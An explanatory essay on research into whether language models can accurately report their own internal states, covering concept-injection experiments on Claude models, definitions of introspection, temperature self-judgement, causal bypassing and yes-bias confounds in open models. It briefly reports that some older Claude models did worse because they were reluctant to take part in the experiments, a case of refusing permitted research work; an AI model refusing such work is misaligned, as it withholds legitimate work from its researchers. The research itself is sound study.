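# Why introspective self-report might appear only in highly capable language models

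## How language models are trained, and the observation to be explained

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models, and when somebody asks one what it is thinking, it answers fluently. That answer alone proves little about the model's internal state, because the training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, and a model can produce similar descriptions whatever is happening inside it. Researchers call a self-description a confabulation if it is plausible but has no basis in the state it describes. An introspective self-report is an accurate statement by a model about its own internal state, caused by that state.

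In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published experiments in which some of its models correctly reported that an experimenter had altered their internal activity, and identified the alteration. The models that did this best were also the most capable tested. Whether this ability appears only in capable models, and why it would, depends on what happens inside a model as it reads and on what its training rewards.

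### Tokens, layers and activations

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The same process produces a sentence beginning with "I", a recipe or a line of code.

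A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to compute the probabilities. Gemma3-27B, the Google model used in most of the experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), has 62 layers. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers in it, together with the intermediate numbers that the layers compute, are the model's activations. The model computes new activations for each token, whereas its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training. "Internal state" refers to the activations.

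Layers also draw on what they computed for earlier tokens, so an earlier internal state can affect a later word without passing through the written text. *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, a news article in Transformer about the Anthropic experiments, reports the pseudonymous alignment researcher Janus's argument that this design in principle gives models access to their own past states. The architecture therefore permits self-report, but training may never lead models to use this access for it.

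Researchers can also partly read a model's activations. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language account of the study, lists patterns that earlier research had found: some distinguish people the model has information about from people it doesn't, some track whether a statement is true, and some hold words the model will write later. In this picture, a concept corresponds to a particular combination of numbers, and adding more of that combination tends to push the output towards the concept.

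### The stages of training

Training starts from random parameters. In pretraining, which has been by far the longest stage for most models, the model assigns probabilities to the next token at each position in a text, and the token that actually came next serves as the training signal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the objective as maximising the sum, over every position t, of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token xₜ after all the tokens before it. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 scores about −0.7 at that position, and one that gave it 0.01 scores about −4.6. The training algorithm then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the score.

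Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with a strong base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, and the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida, and continued with unrelated facts about internet gambling law and the protection of plant varieties. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

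Post-training covers all the later work that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT still trains the model to predict the next token, using the same algorithm and per-token score as pretraining, but the text now consists of example answers to questions and instructions.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred over the other, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. An older method first uses them to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people like, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Lambert stresses that, unlike SFT, preference optimisation compares whole responses and also teaches the model which kinds of answer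 to avoid.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model or, in the newer variant called RL with verifiable rewards, from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

The Olmo 3 models illustrate how training is divided among the stages. The Allen Institute for AI released their training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material such as mathematics and code, then a shorter stage on long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these three stages took about 47 days on a large computing cluster, while SFT, DPO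 and RL together took about nine. The midtraining data already contain instructions and worked reasoning, so even a base model may have been trained on more than raw web text. Lambert puts post-training at about 5% of the computation for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and describes rapid growth in the RL share since.

### Concept injection, step by step

When a model is asked about its internal state, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Concept injection avoids this problem by putting a known state into the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study, applied this method to nine Claude models.

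The experimenter first needs a vector that represents a concept, such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations in one layer at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 unrelated words and averaged those recordings. Subtracting the average from the bread recording removes what all the requests have in common, such as asking for information and calling for a reply, and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. He made 50 such vectors, for words including dust, poetry, volcanoes and algorithms. A vector can also come from two contrasting texts. According to Transformer, the researchers got "betrayal" by comparing two nearly identical sentences, one in which a man keeps his friend's secret and one in which he does not.

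The vector then goes into the same layer while the model is processing something else. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, a follow-up study on open models, has the operation in two lines:

v = a(concept) − a(baseline)

h′ = h + α·v

Here a(concept) and a(baseline) are the recorded activations, h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, h′ is what the later layers receive instead, and α is the strength. Lindsey tried layers throughout the model and strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. In Opus 4.1, a layer about two thirds of the way through worked best, at strengths 2 and 4. A weak injection usually has no visible effect. A very strong one disrupts the output. With "dust" the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one, and with "vegetables" it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

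The surrounding text is always the same. The prompt introduces the writer as a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The question follows: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts at the line break just before the question and continues through the whole reply. On control trials the experimenter injects nothing.

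Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and contained a yes before or together with the concept word. Detection means a yes on an injected trial, identification means naming the concept, and a false positive is a yes on a control trial.

The order matters because identifying the concept is easy on its own. If an experimenter adds a representation of bread to a model's activations, we should expect the model to write about bread. Anthropic showed this in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude with an amplified representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, which mentioned the bridge in recipes and relationship advice. That model gave signs of noticing its fixation only after the bridge had appeared in its own text, where any reader could have noticed it too. Lindsey's study includes similar failures.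 In one, after an injection in a late layer, the model denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and then took back its denial.

If the model says "yes" before anything in the conversation mentions bread, it cannot have worked out the answer by reading its own output. A bread vector also has no obvious tendency to produce the word "yes". To answer yes on injected trials and no on the others, the network has to compute something about its own activations, at least whether they fit the context.

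Two simpler explanations remain, and Lindsey tested both on Opus 4.1. The first is that injection might make a model agree with anything. He injected the same vectors during 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the rate of yes answers did not rise. The second is that the vector might make the model inclined to talk about the injected concept, for example bread, and that saying "yes, I detect a thought" might be the quickest way to do so. He changed the prompt to invite the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and detection stayed at 18% over 50 trials. These controls make both explanations less likely, but they do not identify the mechanism.

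### The observation and the three claims in it

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models, the versions Anthropic offers to customers, claimed to detect anything across 100 control trials. Lindsey told Transformer that the ability to detect injected concepts "emerged without training".

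The samples are small. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so 20% means about ten successes, and choosing the best combination after seeing the results somewhat inflates that rate. Zero false alarms in 100 control trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Neither point undermines the basic finding, since a gap between 20% and 3% would still need explaining, but both matter more for ranking models.

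The statement that introspective self-report emerges only in highly capable models combines three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that the ability appears late, meaning that weak models lack it and strong ones have it. This has to be measured, and the answer depends partly on the scale used. The 2026 scale comparison in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a study of small open models, found the ability reliably in models with two to three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, while models with one billion performed at or below chance. "Late" can also refer to the stage of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that one Olmo model could not tell injected trials from controls as a base model or after SFT, but began to do so after DPO.

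Another claim is that nobody trained the ability directly. Injection is an experimental technique that the models never encountered in training, so Lindsey infers that whatever detects it must have developed for some other purpose. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of what Claude's training contained. Even if the claim is true, training may have rewarded the ability indirectly, or it may have taught some models to deny having internal states and so hidden an ability they had.

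The last claim, that capability causes the ability, could be false even if the other two are true. Opus 4 and 4.1 were also among the newest models in the comparison, and they differ from the older ones in data and post-training as well as capability. Lindsey acknowledges that the set of models was not well controlled, and told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line".

There are two kinds of explanation for the pattern. According to the first, based on incentives, a network learns what its training rewards, and pretraining hardly ever rewards accurate reports of the model's own state, so the ability has to wait until post-training, or a need to model its own behaviour, rewards it indirectly. This argument starts from the philosopher Robert Long's observation, cited in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), that models learn to reproduce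 text, not to make accurate statements about themselves. According to the second, apparent introspection comes with general capability, because circuits that serve other purposes, such as detecting that something does not fit its context, will also detect an injected concept once they are good enough, without any mechanism dedicated to self-access.

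## What counts as introspective self-report

Researchers define introspection in language models differently. Under the loosest definition, a model introspects whenever it accurately describes one of its own states and that state helped cause the description. Stricter definitions also require the model to represent the state as its own, or to describe it more accurately than any observer using the same amount of computation could. The same experimental result can therefore count as evidence of introspection under one definition but not another, and an explanation of why introspection might appear only in highly capable models may apply to only some of these definitions.

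### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria, each of which excludes something that could be mistaken for introspection.

A self-report is accurate if its description is true. Models often claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have, and their accounts of how they did a calculation can differ from what the network computed.

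A self-description is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the design that nearly all current language models share). It learned to give this answer in training and does so without inspecting its own architecture, so the statement is accurate but ungrounded.

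Internality means that the state influences the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. For example, a model that a user has tricked into breaking its rules may work out from its own odd replies that something has gone wrong. This is useful, but Lindsey excludes it because the evidence is in the replies.

Lindsey's last criterion, metacognitive representation, comes from a thought experiment. An experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it more likely to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The answer is accurate, depends on the stimulation, and could not be inferred from earlier text. But until the final word, nothing in the network represented what the thought was. Lindsey therefore requires the network to represent the fact about its state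 (here, that there is a thought about love) before or while it writes the report.

Lindsey states that he does not demonstrate this directly. His indirect evidence is that the detection question asks for a yes or no, and pushing a model towards a concept does not by itself determine which answer it gives. He also ran a weaker version of the test, injecting concepts during the question "What are you thinking about?" and a similar one. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the concept more often than the other models, but he gives this result less weight because an impulse to talk about the concept would be enough to produce it. When he asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42% over 50 trials, but only two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

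A model's yes may still show less than Lindsey hopes. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activation vector exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could be accurate, grounded and internal without representing the state as a state. They compare an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, with a "reflective" program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model uses its activations for everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive, so using them is not enough for introspection. To test what a yes indicates, Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no direct change to its activations. Four open models frequently classified these trials as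 injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Their yes seems to mean that something is unusual, rather than specifically that their activations were altered.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It adopts Lindsey's four criteria and claims that the network meets a "functional" version of the fourth, because it processes information about its state, and regulates whether to express it, before it generates an answer. Lindsey's criterion requires a processing stage between state and report, which the threshold rule lacks. Showing that this stage represents a fact about the model, and not just an oddity in the input, is a further step.

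An accurate statement that the state causes from inside the model meets the criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality, and leaves metacognitive representation open.

### The lightweight definition and the temperature experiment

Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind use a less demanding definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process that connects that state or mechanism to the report. This process may pass through the model's own writing. They draw on a family of theories on which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behavior.

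Even this definition excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan, for example, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed brainstorming, imagery and revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They attribute this description to imitation of human writers.

Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The last layer gives every candidate token a score z, and the sampling program makes each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the scores of two tokens differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 55 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, seven times as likely at 1, and less than three times as likely at 2. When asked directly, Gemini Pro 1.0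 usually denied having such a setting. It did better when asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its temperature from that sentence. At 0.5 it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led to the answer, so the setting causally influenced the report. These were selected examples, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often the model was right.

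Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, and the person correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, so the lightweight definition counts it as introspection, but the experimenter could have read the thermometer just as well. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same or less computation and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. The process need not be very reliable in absolute terms. They argue that the model's own report adds nothing in practice if an outside evaluator can get the same information with as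 little computation.

They then tested the temperature case on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), then judged its own temperature as high or low. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, asked for a "crazy" one, or specified no style. They varied the real temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and ran each prompt three times at each setting, for 567 sentences per model. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the true setting. The subject mattered less, although three of the four answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures. The models were judging the style of the sentence, which the prompt had dictated.

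In a second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above, and had all four models guess the temperature used for each one from the prompt and the sentence. A model with special access to its own setting should have judged itself more accurately than it judged other models or than they judged it, but neither kind of judgement was more accurate than chance.

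The temperature reports fail the strict definition, and only individual correct reports, like the two about elephants, meet the lightweight one, because the models were not accurate over the whole set. The test also reveals little about activations. A program applies the temperature after the network has finished computing the scores, so the model's only evidence about it is the text it has already produced. Any reader can see that text too, so privileged access was hardly possible on this task.

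In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova raises a different objection to the lightweight definition. She argues that someone who is genuinely introspecting cannot be mistaken about whose state it is. A person who feels pain, for example, cannot wonder whether the pain is somebody else's. The temperature report fails this test because it relies on text that would support the same judgement about a different system. Comșa and Shanahan partly concede this. They asked for each report within a single reply because a model given another model's conversation would continue as if the words were its own. Zakharova also holds that current models lack the persistent subject that self-knowledge requires. If she is right about that, no current model introspects, however capable it is, and the experiments measure self-monitoring.

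### Facts that the training data do not contain

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different test, based on where the information came from. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true when GPT-4o writes it, but that sentence very probably appears in its training data or its prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may or may not pass. If the model received plenty of negative feedback on such problems in training, another model could draw the same conclusion from that feedback. Without it, the report might be introspective.

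Binder and colleagues apply the test to a model's predictions of how it would answer a question, and report that fine-tuned models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same examples did. The definition restricts where M1's information can come from but not how M1 gets it. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation, in which the network computes the answer it would give and then some property of that answer, such as whether it is an even number, without writing the answer down. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access but deny that it involves any representation of the model's own states, since the network may only be computing its answer as usual and then taking one more step.

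Researchers have also changed what they ask models to report on. A model predicting its own answers is reporting on a disposition, which its parameters fix, whereas an injected concept is a temporary state of its activations. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection entirely in terms of dispositions, as reasoning inside the network about the model's own policy, meaning the way it responds to inputs. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their policies, but that performance does not carry over simply from one task or model to another.

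### Abilities that resemble it

Four abilities regularly get mistaken for introspective self-report, and most disputes over particular experiments turn on one of them.

Self-description learned from documents, such as "I am GPT-4o", is in principle the easiest kind to spot. It is hard to spot when the fact is less well known. As more articles about how language models behave enter the training data, a model can describe its typical weaknesses correctly from those articles alone.

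The temperature reports are inferences from visible text, and a model can also draw inferences from text that somebody else wrote. In one well-known design, experimenters use a model's activations to label a set of sentences, show the model some labelled examples in a prompt, and ask it to label new ones. Success doesn't show that the model knows its own activations, because it could infer the labels from the sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input representations, before any layer had processed them, and these matched or beat the model. In a related version, where the labels followed the ethical content of the sentences, they scrambled the link between labels and meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common label.

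Calibrated confidence is harder to classify. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns an 80% probability are right. Lindsey cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that larger models are reasonably well calibrated when the answer options come in the right format, and that fine-tuning can teach models to predict whether they know an answer. This looks like knowledge of one's own knowledge, but in an earlier case study by Lindsey and others, the circuit that responds to whether the model knows a given person or thing seemed to operate separately from the circuits that retrieve facts about them. A model may therefore say it has never heard of somebody because the name is unfamiliar, without checking what it has stored. Robert Long still considers models' ability to estimate their own uncertainty a rudimentary form of introspection. Both positions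 seem defensible to the extent that unfamiliarity is itself an internal state, since a report of unfamiliarity could be based on that state without reflecting the stored facts.

The last of the four is a steered model that simply talks about the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", a model in Lindsey's experiments denied having any injected thought, then said that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The concept reached the output, but the report was false. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) also found, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, that large open models could detect an injection and still name the wrong concept.

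### Causal bypassing

The obvious test of grounding is to change an internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the intervention can affect the report without acting through that state, which they call causal bypassing. The report is then accurate and changes with the intervention, but the state did not cause it.

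Morris and Plunkett give three examples. Fine-tuning a model to take risks may also store the sentence "I am risk-seeking" somewhere in its parameters. In that case, the model would still describe itself as risk-seeking even if it lost its taste for risk. A hint in a prompt may affect a model's reasoning and separately lead it to mention the hint. The third example is a model identifying an injected concept, since injecting a vector for bread makes the model write about bread anyway.

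Morris and Plunkett considered the detection half of Lindsey's experiment an exception, because they saw no way for a concept vector to produce a yes except through the altered state. A commenter found another way, and they amended their post to acknowledge it. Suppose a playwright has bet $1,000 that she can work the word "aardvark" into her play. She writes a scene in which a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he notices anything, and the patient says yes, he sees an aardvark. The playwright has seen nothing, but she needed the yes to get to the aardvark. An injected vector might likewise produce a yes by pushing the model to talk about the concept. Lindsey replied to this objection with a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The commenter called the result decent evidence but still wanted more experiments. Someone in the discussion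 also suggested telling the model that the experimenter sometimes injects thoughts about one concept, then injecting a different one. A push to talk about the second concept should then favour "no".

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, measured bypassing by choosing internal states simple enough to change exactly. They fine-tuned small models to report single internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron at one token. On unseen text, the reports correlated highly with the true values. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running and asked again. For neurons in late layers, at any token except the last, the reports no longer tracked the value at all. The models had learned to use other signals to estimate the value the neuron would normally have. The reports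 followed the replaced value well only for early layers when the token was close to the question, with correlations up to 0.86.

Tang and colleagues then trained on replaced values as well. Their training objective has the form

loss = w · (error on natural values) + (1 − w) · (error on replaced values) + a penalty for drift in the model's other behaviour

This removed most of the bypassing and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, although the skill did not extend to neurons or layers outside the training set. Their evaluation also exposes a gap in concept injection. A model that reports replaced values well but natural values badly has learned to detect tampering and cannot read its ordinary states. Concept injection tests only tampered states, so success there does not show whether the model can report natural ones.

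Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the network for evidence that self-reports are grounded. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines, according to random weights on features like noise and price. The training never stated these weights. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported in a separate conversation correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers then trained 32 pairs of small add-on modules, with one accurate and one inaccurate self-reporter in each pair, and measured which parts of each module mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical,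 the overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate modules and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, as we would expect if accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. The setting is narrow, though, and shared parts are evidence of a common cause but don't prove it.

### Which ability appears late?

Under the lightweight definition, it is easy to explain why capable models would do better. Judging the sampling temperature from a sentence takes reading skill and some knowledge of what random text looks like, and both improve with general capability. The model needs no access to its activations, so another equally capable model should do as well given the same sentence.

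A more capable model is better at judging both itself and other models, so capability alone does not create the advantage over an outside model that Song and colleagues require for privileged access. If the advantage appeared only in strong models, something must have improved their access to themselves in particular. One candidate is self-simulation, in which a network computes its answer and then a property of that answer in a single pass. This may take more layers, which would tie the ability to model size even without any monitoring of internal states.

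Self-reports that are accurate, grounded and internal do not seem to require a large model. The threshold rule is trivial to build, and one of the models that Tang and colleagues trained to give causally grounded reports has just one billion parameters. If small models do not report their states without such training, the more likely reason is that their training did not reward it, or that the relevant information is stored where the reporting circuits cannot use it. Results from Atkinson and colleagues fit the second explanation. Models of every size they tried, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to make the right choices, but only the largest began to describe the new preferences correctly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became markedly more accurate. They suspect that the preferences have to be stored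 early enough for later layers to put them into words. So an ability that had seemed to depend on scale depended at least partly on where training stored the information.

A high capability threshold seems most natural for metacognitive representation, since a network would need something like a concept of its own states before it could apply one. Lindsey's experiments test this criterion only indirectly, so the 20% success rate of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 does not establish the point at which metacognitive representation appears.

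## How closely self-report tracks capability across models

If introspective self-report appears only in highly capable models, weak models should score near zero and models above some level of capability should begin to succeed. Testing this requires a task that measures the same thing in every model and a capability ranking that does not depend on that task, but no published comparison has both.

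### Nine Claude models on four tasks

Lindsey tested Haiku 3, Sonnet 3, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This is their order of release, which he takes as a rough order of capability too. The main exception is Opus 3, which beats the 3.5 models in some areas. For the injected-thoughts task he took each model's best combination of layer and strength and calculated

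net score = (rate of correct detection and naming on injected trials) − (rate of false positives on control trials)

None of the nine models gave a false positive, so the net score equals the success rate. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 stood out at 20%. Some of the other seven succeeded at lower rates, but Lindsey found no strong link between their scores and capability. If self-report improved steadily with capability, those seven should also have ranked in order of capability.

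The test may have been too coarse to show such an order. With so few trials, the Opus 4 models' lead over a model at zero is solid, but a gap between 4% and 10% means little. Choosing the best setting makes this worse, because a model that truly succeeded on 4% of trials at each of 40 settings would typically show 10% or 12% at its best one. Opus 4.1 is also an update of Opus 4, so their similar scores are close to a single observation. The choice of words matters too, since Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as justice, betrayal and tradition, and the 50 words in the comparison are mostly concrete ones such as boulders and trumpets.

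Weaker models look more capable in the other three experiments. In one, Lindsey injected a concept such as bread only while the model was reading an unrelated sentence. In separate runs, he asked what word the model was thinking about and asked it to repeat the sentence. A grader matched the reported word against a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. To pass, a model also had to copy the sentence exactly. All nine models did far better than chance, with Opus 4 and 4.1 on top. Lindsey does not find this surprising, because earlier research had shown that middle and late layers hold representations more abstract than the words themselves. The question also presupposes that there is a thought to report. A model that passes this test but fails on injected thoughts can retrieve a concept when told to look for it, but does not notice that one is there.

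In another experiment, Lindsey did not tell the models about injection. He asked each model for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, replaced its answer with a random word, and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Models normally called the word an accident. When he injected the matching concept while the model was processing the sentence, they more often said they had meant to say it. In Opus 4.1, injecting the concept after the random word had no similar effect, so the model seems to check the word against what it had computed earlier. Lindsey scored each model by the largest drop in how often it called the word an accident, compared with either no injection or the injection of an unrelated concept. The drop was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many of the other models showed a smaller one.

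The last experiment runs against the trend. Lindsey told the models to write out a sentence while thinking, or while not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations aligned with the vector for that word. All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but the difference between the two instructions was typically larger in the older and less capable models. In Opus 4.1 the representation faded to its ordinary level by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it remained in the final layer, where it could influence the next word. Lindsey suggests that the older models represent the word as something like an impulse to say it, and adds that this task may not require introspective awareness as he defines it.

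Within the Claude family, only the ability to notice an injection when asked seems to emerge late, and the evidence for that is one pair of closely related models that did better than the rest. Lindsey acknowledges many uncontrolled differences between the models, but he could partly check their effect with Anthropic's "helpful-only" variants, which share the production models' pretraining but had different post-training meant to reduce refusals. The variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 claimed to detect an injection much more often on injected trials than on controls. Lindsey reports that some older production models do worse than their variants because they are reluctant to take part. A ranking by capability cannot explain a difference between two models with the same pretraining.

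### Why a yes can mislead

Outside Anthropic, researchers can only inject concepts into models whose parameters are public, and most of those they have tested are far smaller than Claude Opus is likely to be. Lindsey's yes-or-no question is a poor test for small models. In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), the physicist Victor Godet put a shortened version of it to Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, and injected the difference between "Hi! How are you?" and the same greeting in capitals. As expected, the model began to answer yes. But under the same injection, it also sometimes answered yes when asked whether it believed that 1+1=3.

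Godet tracked the gap z(Yes) − z(No) between the last layer's scores for the two words. Raising e to the power of this gap gives the odds of yes against no. Injection moved the gap in the same way for the question about an injected thought and the question about a sum, across layers and strengths. At a strength of around 6, Mistral answered yes to the first question and no to the second, which looks just like introspection. Godet attributes this to the gap having different starting values for the two questions.

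Suppose the gap starts at −3 for the question about injected thoughts and at −8 for the sum, and the injection adds 4 to both. The probability of a yes then rises from 5% to 73% for the injected thought, and from almost 0% to 2% for the sum. Although the injection shifted both gaps equally, anyone counting yes answers would conclude that the model had detected something.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Ely Hahami, Ishaan Sinha and Lavik Jain repeated this check on Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, with 40 combinations of layer and strength. The shifts on the detection question and on control questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, had a correlation of 0.999. The average difference between them was −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. An appendix cites the same correlation as confirmation that the model's "yes" is genuine, but the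 main text's reading is better, because a shift that is just as large on control questions is no evidence of sensitivity to injected thoughts.

The bias varies between models, however. In *Introspection or entropy?* (2026), Agastya Sridharan tested 14 open models from five families and subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The average over all models was +0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to +0.16), so on average there was no detection beyond the bias. Some models scored far from this average in both directions, with Qwen-1.7B at +4.14, Llama-3B at +3.27, OLMo-7B at −2.79 and Qwen-32B at −2.83. The two highest scores Sridharan quotes belong to small models, which is the opposite of what a capability threshold predicts.

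Sridharan attributes most of the shifts to how confident the model was before injection. Questions that start with a strong no move furthest towards yes, and questions that start with a strong yes, such as whether the Earth is round, tend to move towards no. On this account, injection mostly makes the model less sure of whatever it was going to say. Another researcher objected that Sridharan kept injecting while the model answered, which adds a lot of noise. In that researcher's own experiments, the injection affects only an earlier part of the conversation and stops before the question, so a correct answer has to come from what the model stored. This is a fair objection to the deflationary conclusion, but Sridharan's criticism still applies to the yes-or-no rates from studies that keep injecting during the answer, including Lindsey's.

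It is less clear what this means for the Claude results. Godet says his experiments have no bearing on larger models, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models may not have the problem. Lindsey found no rise in yes answers to unrelated questions in his control, but he counted answers and did not compare score gaps. In the worked example above, such a count would have missed almost all of the bias. The scores behind Claude's answers would settle the question, but only Anthropic can measure them under injection.

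### Asking where instead of whether

Hahami and colleagues instead use two questions where a general push towards answering yes cannot help. For sentence localisation, they show the model a numbered list of sentences, inject a vector while it processes one of them, and ask which sentence has the injected thought. They repeat this with the injection in every position, so a bias towards one number does not help. For strength comparison, they inject the same vector into two sentences, more strongly into one, ask which has the stronger thought, and then swap the strengths. In both tasks they read the answer from the scores of the number tokens rather than from a written reply.

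One study tested three Llama models and three of Google's Gemma-4 models on 1,000 vectors, half built from concrete nouns and half from pairs of contrasting ideas such as determinism and indeterminism. On the contrasting ideas, peak accuracy on strength comparison rose from about 85% in the two-billion-parameter Gemma to about 90% at four billion and about 95% in the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model above one billion parameters beat chance on both tasks, but Llama-1B did not.

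These are peaks, again at the best layer and strength for each model. The paper also reports averages over all settings for the Llama models, from a separate evaluation with ten sentences instead of five:

| Untrained model | Localisation, best setting (chance 20%) | Localisation, average (chance 10%) | Strength comparison, average (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 20% or less | 9.6% | 30.2% |
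| Llama-3B | about 65% | 14.4% | 41.6% |
| Llama-8B | about 88% | 16.8% | 44.1% |

Larger models still score higher in every column, but the averages are close to chance or below it, partly because they include settings where the injection is too weak to matter. The strength-comparison scores below 50% are stranger. Each pair appears with the strengths in both orders, so a model that ignored the injection and always named the same sentence would score exactly 50%. Llama-1B's average of 30% suggests that it often reacts to the injection but picks the sentence with the weaker one. It may therefore be able to detect the injection despite failing the task, which fits with its sharp improvement after a little training on the task.

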